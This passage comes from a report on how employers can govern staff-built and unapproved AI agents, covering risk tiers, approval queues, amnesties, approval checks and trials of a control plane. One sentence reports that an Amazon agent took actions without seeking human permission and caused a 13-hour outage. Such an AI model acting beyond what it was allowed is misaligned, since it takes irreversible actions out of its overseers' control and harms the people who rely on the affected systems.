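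| Put checks in the infrastructure | Anthropic's sandbox, which cut permission prompts by 84% | Good for saving effort; weaker for preventing harm | Users ask to work outside the protected area |
| Let staff declare agents without punishment | The IT services firm whose employee helped to replace a hidden database | Weak; a single case | Independent checks find agents that nobody declared |
| Answer complaints | Amazon, which allowed Claude Code after engineers protested | Weak; the company also had commercial reasons | Complaints stop but personal use continues |
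| Bind executives to the same rules | PagerDuty's survey, in which 81% thought leaders got different treatment | Weak; it measured beliefs | Most exceptions go to senior staff |

### A good tool first, then a few blocks

Supplying an approved AI tool achieves little if it cannot do the job. In a survey covered by the Journal of Accountancy, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* describes unapproved use in government agencies that already have authorised tools, and notes that cheap or free AI lets buyers skip the central IT department's checks. Before blocking anything, an employer could ask a few people in each department to do a normal week's work with the approved tool, to find out whether it can handle tasks such as opening scanned invoices.

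A block is most useful at a point that many unapproved agents have to pass through. In a presentation on how it governs its own agents, Microsoft (2026) explains that its employees cannot give outside apps access to company data by clicking "Allow", but can request an app through a form. A setting like this would stop the clerk from connecting a home copy of OpenClaw to the company mailbox, and would work equally well on an agent released next month.

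Other blocks get in the way of ordinary work. Britain's NCSC gives the example of stopping staff from using cloud storage to work with outside organisations. Staff who have to exchange files with a supplier will find another way, possibly one with no security.

### What an agent can reach and do

Product and model names are a poor basis for sorting agents. In a response to a financial regulators' consultation, Certavixx Technologies imagines one AI model doing three jobs: summarising internal research, recommending credit decisions to a human underwriter, and making payments. A rule based on the technology would treat all three alike. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the legal side, and tells providers to start with an inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects.

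Microsoft sorts its own agents into four tiers. The last column of the table is an illustration using the clerk's agent.

| Tier | What happens | What the clerk's agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Automatic approval | Draft replies from letters the clerk can already open |
| Yellow | Publication while reviewers check it | Draft replies for the whole accounts team |
| Amber | Publication only after approval | Send the replies itself |
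| Red | Needs a high-risk exception | Change suppliers' bank details |

The criteria include how sensitive the data are, whether the agent can write as well as read, whether it acts outside the company's systems, and how much it does on its own. Microsoft also asks whether administrators could detect and block the agent if it went wrong.

Under the rules in Microsoft's *Governing AI agents at scale* (2026), agents made with the company's simplest tools, which only retrieve information, need no review. An employee who builds a somewhat more capable agent in a personal workspace can share it with up to 10 people. Custom agents for the company-wide catalogue need security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI reviews. The 10-person limit keeps a bad answer from spreading far, but it would be little protection against an agent with access to the payment system, because such an agent can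 do serious damage with one user.

Microsoft could hardly review all its enabled apps and agents by hand, because it had more than 500,000 of them in April 2026. At one hour each, the reviews would occupy about 280 people for a year. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) reports that the company uses automated rules to decide which agents need attention, and that it considers its approach unfinished. There seem to be no public figures on how many agents fall into each tier or how often a risky one ends up in the wrong tier.

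The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, went further by authorising a platform and letting staff build on it. All 3 million personnel could create agents and share them with their teams for immediate use, according to the department's *Launch of Agent Designer*. Staff built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks, according to *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (Breaking Defense, April 2026). By June, the total had reached hundreds of thousands, according to the department's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2026).

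No committee could have approved agents at that speed, so the case is good evidence that an instant route can handle heavy demand. It is much weaker evidence that the agents were beneficial. The 103,000 agents had recorded about 1.1 million sessions, an average of 11 each, so many were probably experiments. Fortune (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether the work the department does with AI is any good. The figures also don't show whether staff gave up any unapproved agents.

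The General Services Administration, which buys property and technology for the US government, combines the two approaches. *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) describes an approved chatbot for every employee and a committee that reviews every AI request. Uses already in production must be registered again each year. Such a committee may work well until demand grows. GAO counted 571 AI uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024 (*Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, 2025).

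### A queue that grows by 20 requests a week

A hypothetical company receives 60 requests a week to approve agents, and its reviewers can handle 40. The backlog grows by 20 a week, so after ten weeks 200 requests are waiting. Someone who applies then will wait five weeks for the reviewers to clear the requests ahead.

If *a* requests arrive each week and weekly capacity is *c*, the backlog after *t* weeks is (*a* − *c*) × *t*, and the wait is the backlog divided by *c*.

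| | Reviewers check every agent | 70% qualify for instant registration |
|---|---|---|
| Requests each week | 60 | 60 |
| Requests that need review | 60 | 18 |
| Review capacity | 40 | 40 |
| Backlog after ten weeks | 200 | 0 |
| Wait for a new applicant | 5 weeks | No lasting queue |

Letting one-third of requests through, rather than 70%, would be enough to stop the queue from growing, since that leaves 40 a week for the reviewers. If the company doubts its ability to sort agents, it could begin with half and still have room for 10 more reviews each week.

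Demand could eventually use up this spare capacity. If requests doubled to 120 a week and 70% still qualified, reviewers would have 36 to handle, and one busy week could create a queue. Some growth would be welcome, because a faster process should bring in requests from people who would otherwise have said nothing.

A deadline for reviewing requests only works if the company has enough reviewers to meet it. Under the original arrangement, a company that promised to answer within a week would start missing that deadline after only two weeks. New Zealand's NCSC recommends a fast approval route with clear timelines, which at least lets the clerk plan around the wait. The company also has to decide what happens when reviewers miss the deadline. Approving late requests automatically would favour people who applied in a busy week, while refusing them would penalise applicants for the company's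 delay. A temporary permit with reduced permissions avoids both problems. The clerk's agent could draft replies from the first day, but couldn't send any until somebody had reviewed the agent.

### The cost of a risky agent in the low tier

Instant registration will sometimes let through an agent that needed a review. Suppose that each agent saves its user half an hour a day and that an hour of work is worth $40. A user who waits five weeks for approval then loses 12.5 hours, worth $500. For every 100 agents, instant registration saves $50,000. If one of those agents needed a review, instant registration is still a net gain as long as the review would have prevented less than $50,000 of harm.

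The comparison depends heavily on how well the alternative, a review, would work. If a well-staffed team answered within a week, a review would cost each user only $100, so the same 100 registrations would save $10,000. Reviewers also miss things, and some staff would run the agent at home rather than wait, so a review would prevent less harm than it appears to.

An agent that pays invoices could do $50,000 of damage in an afternoon if it is put in the wrong tier, while one that drafts letters is unlikely to do that much. The platform should therefore set the tier from the agent's actual permissions, not from what its builder wrote on a form. If agents in the low tier cannot pay anyone, a careless answer on the form does much less harm.

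Permissions can also change after registration. BCG, a consulting firm, warns that another team may take over an agent and inherit access that nobody reviewed for the new purpose. An agent should go through the sorting again whenever it gains a tool or a data source.

Read-only access isn't always low-risk. According to the British NCSC briefing covered by ITPro, an attacker who exploits an agent gains the agent's data and privileges. A read-only assistant that can see every salary in the company therefore belongs in a higher tier.

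Spot checks can show how often the sorting fails. In the queue example, reviewers have 22 reviews a week to spare. If they used 20 of these on randomly chosen low-tier agents, they would have checked 100 after five weeks. Even if they found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or about 65 misplaced agents a year at 42 instant registrations a week. The company would need a larger sample before it gave the low tier more freedom.

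An employer can also draw the line in the wrong place to save time. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the US government's personnel office told agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants probably does not belong in the category that requires more risk management. Rejected applicants have little chance of noticing an error, so spot checks matter more for these tools than in a tier where users can see the mistakes. The office may still be right about tools that only sort paperwork.

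### Checks that cost the user little

BCG recommends templates in which an agent's identity, registration and monitoring are already set up. A developer fills in one form to get a working starting point, then adds the part specific to the agent's task. BCG says this cut setup from weeks to a day. The firm sells advice on such systems and gives no underlying data, so the size of the saving is uncertain. Still, a template removes paperwork that would otherwise make an unapproved script quicker to build.

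The company's own systems can also refuse requests from unregistered agents. This would stop some agents that run on a home computer, which a laptop scan cannot do. It would not stop an agent that logs in with the clerk's password, or a clerk who pastes a letter into a chatbot.

Infrastructure also has to let administrators stop many agents at once. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) points out that many agents in an organisation may use the same model, so one flaw could affect all of them. It recommends authorising and monitoring each deployed agent separately. Administrators could use a registry of each agent's model to identify which ones to stop.

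Some employers want these checks because they lack the staff to do anything else. Rudolf Rojas of the US Department of Agriculture says the department no longer has the resources to keep a person involved (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas would give agents minimal privileges and monitor the networks continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, still wants people involved. Neither Rojas nor Phogat gives results, but their views would conflict less if people reviewed only the actions that technical limits cannot make safe.

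### Letting staff declare agents they already run

The Australian Government advises employers to make it safe for staff to disclose their AI use. Compliance Podcast Network's *The 30-Day Shadow-AI Amnesty* proposes a fixed amnesty period that starts with disclosure instead of punishment, and Built In's *Why Smart Companies Are Granting AI Immunity to Their Employees* describes companies that already run such programmes. There seem to be no public figures on how many tools or agents amnesties have uncovered, so the case for them rests mainly on what staff say about fear of punishment.

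Employees have less reason to declare an agent they have been using secretly if the company will immediately switch it off. The company should therefore let low-risk agents keep running and give the others the same temporary permits as new applicants. It can then ask for what it most needs to know, such as which accounts each agent uses and where it stores its passwords.

Sorting agents into tiers helps here too. If staff declared 300 agents and 30% needed review, the reviewers in the queue example could use their spare capacity to clear those 90 in about four weeks. Without tiers, all 300 would need review, which would add seven and a half weeks of work to a queue that was already growing.

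An amnesty should exclude people who took data for a competitor, and the company may still have a legal duty to report a leak that a declaration reveals. A 30-day amnesty also doesn't cover agents that staff install after it closes. Britain's NCSC recommends a no-blame approach at all times, which suggests making the amnesty permanent for people who come forward. It would then be easier to justify penalties for someone who hid an agent when registering it would have taken five minutes.

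### Complaints, managers and executives

A complaints channel needs enough people to answer it. The Library of Congress runs a protected space where staff can try out AI. At the conference Will reported on, the library's director of digital strategy said it often gets more proposals than it can support. People whose proposals get no reply may conclude that asking is pointless, as some employees at the energy company did. A public list of requests, each with a decision, a reason and a date, would let one answer serve everyone who wanted the same tool.

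Rules that apply to executives should also apply to line managers. In the Journal of Accountancy's survey, 57% of employees who used unapproved tools said their direct managers knew. Managers who know about an agent could be required to get it registered, but unless registration is easy, this requirement would mainly lead managers to avoid asking about agents.

Sorting agents by what they can access would often put an executive's agent in a higher tier than a clerk's, because the executive's account can open more. An executive who thinks the process is too slow then has a reason to fix it for everyone. Private exceptions for executives would remove that reason from the people best placed to speed up the process.

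### When friction is worth its price

A deliberate delay makes sense when a mistake would be expensive and nobody could undo it. If *p* is the chance that an action is wrong, *q* the chance that a check catches the mistake, and *L* the loss it would cause, the check is worth its cost *c* when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

In a hypothetical example, one action in 500 is wrong, and a clerk's check catches half of the mistakes and takes two minutes, or $1.33 of the clerk's time. For a payment that could lose $20,000, each check prevents an average of $20 in losses. For a letter that would cost $50 to put right, it prevents five cents. The payment check would still be worthwhile, preventing an average of $5.44 in losses, if the clerk caught only 13.6% of mistakes, the same share of dangerous commands that the testers caught in Anthropic's experiment.

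If the clerk also had to approve letters and got used to clicking "yes", the payment check would become less effective. Approval requests therefore have to be rare to work where they matter. According to Breaking Defense, the Amazon agent behind the 13-hour outage acted without asking for human permission. Asking would have interrupted someone only once.

Confidential data should be treated similarly, because an upload can't be undone either. The check is harder to avoid if it is built into the system that holds the data. For example, a limit on who can export the customer database applies no matter which tool an employee plans to use.

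The timing of a check also matters. Nava, which builds digital services for public agencies, notes that caseworkers often help people apply for benefits in live sessions with limited time, and that an interruption could disrupt the AI agent's work. One review just before submission would suit this work better than a question at every field. It would also give the client, who has to live with the result, a chance to correct mistakes.

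Some actions need less friction if the employer makes them reversible. A system that keeps deleted files for 30 days can let an agent tidy a folder without asking. A bank that holds the first payment to a new account for a day gives someone time to notice a fraud, and the clerk can do other work in the meantime. For large payments, Certavixx supports approval by two people. This takes twice as much attention, so it is hard to justify for routine bills.

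### How to test whether a control plane helps

A company could introduce its control plane in some departments before others and compare those that have it with those still waiting. With 12 departments, it might draw lots to form four groups of three, then start one group every three months until every department has the system. Drawing lots matters because departments that volunteer to go first may already have few unapproved agents.

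The company should begin counting unapproved agents at least three months before the first group starts using the control plane, with the same method everywhere. A team that doesn't run the control plane could count them using connected apps, expense claims and network logs. The count shouldn't rely on the control plane's own discovery software, because if only the departments that had adopted it could detect agents on laptops, their count would jump on the first day even if nobody had installed anything new.

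Measuring the use of unapproved agents on personal devices requires an anonymous survey, preferably run by an outside organisation. The table uses invented figures to show how many employees per 100 run an unapproved agent. The survey row includes only people whose agents the independent count cannot detect, so that no one is counted twice.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting departments: independent count | 14 | 4 | −10 |
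| Adopting departments: personal devices only, from survey | 6 | 14 | +8 |
| Waiting departments: independent count | 14 | 16 | +2 |
| Waiting departments: personal devices only, from survey | 6 | 8 | +2 |

Subtracting the change in the waiting departments gives a fall of 12 in the independent count and a rise of 6 on personal devices. The control plane therefore reduced the total by 6 per 100, and half of the apparent improvement was displacement to personal devices. An employer that looked only at the adopting departments would see the total fall from 20 to 18 and underestimate the benefit, because it would miss the growth in the waiting departments.

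Employees may not trust a promise of anonymity. A standard technique called randomised response gives them better protection. Each person rolls a die in private, answers "yes" on a one and "no" on a six, and tells the truth on any other number. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but if *π* is the true share, the expected share of "yes" answers is

1/6 + (2/3) × *π*.

If 30% answer "yes", the estimate is 20%. This estimate is less precise than one from an ordinary survey. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for one group and about twice that for a comparison like the one in the table. Most employers would do better with an ordinary anonymous survey, even though some people will stay silent. But if the control plane makes staff more secretive, the survey will underestimate displacement in the departments that have it.

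With only twelve departments, one team's new project could change the result. Staff may also copy agents from colleagues in another group. The company should treat a small difference as inconclusive and avoid announcing new penalties to everyone halfway through the trial.

If a company speeds up approvals at the same time as it introduces the control plane, the test measures their combined effect. A larger company could separate the two effects by setting a two-day limit on reviews in a randomly chosen half of its departments. If the number of unapproved agents falls only in those departments, the company should spend on reviewers before it buys more discovery software.

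The count can also fall because the company approved more agents without making any of them safer. Evaluators should therefore record how many agents can change or send sensitive data, how many of those have a named owner, and how many serious incidents occur, whether or not the agents involved were approved.
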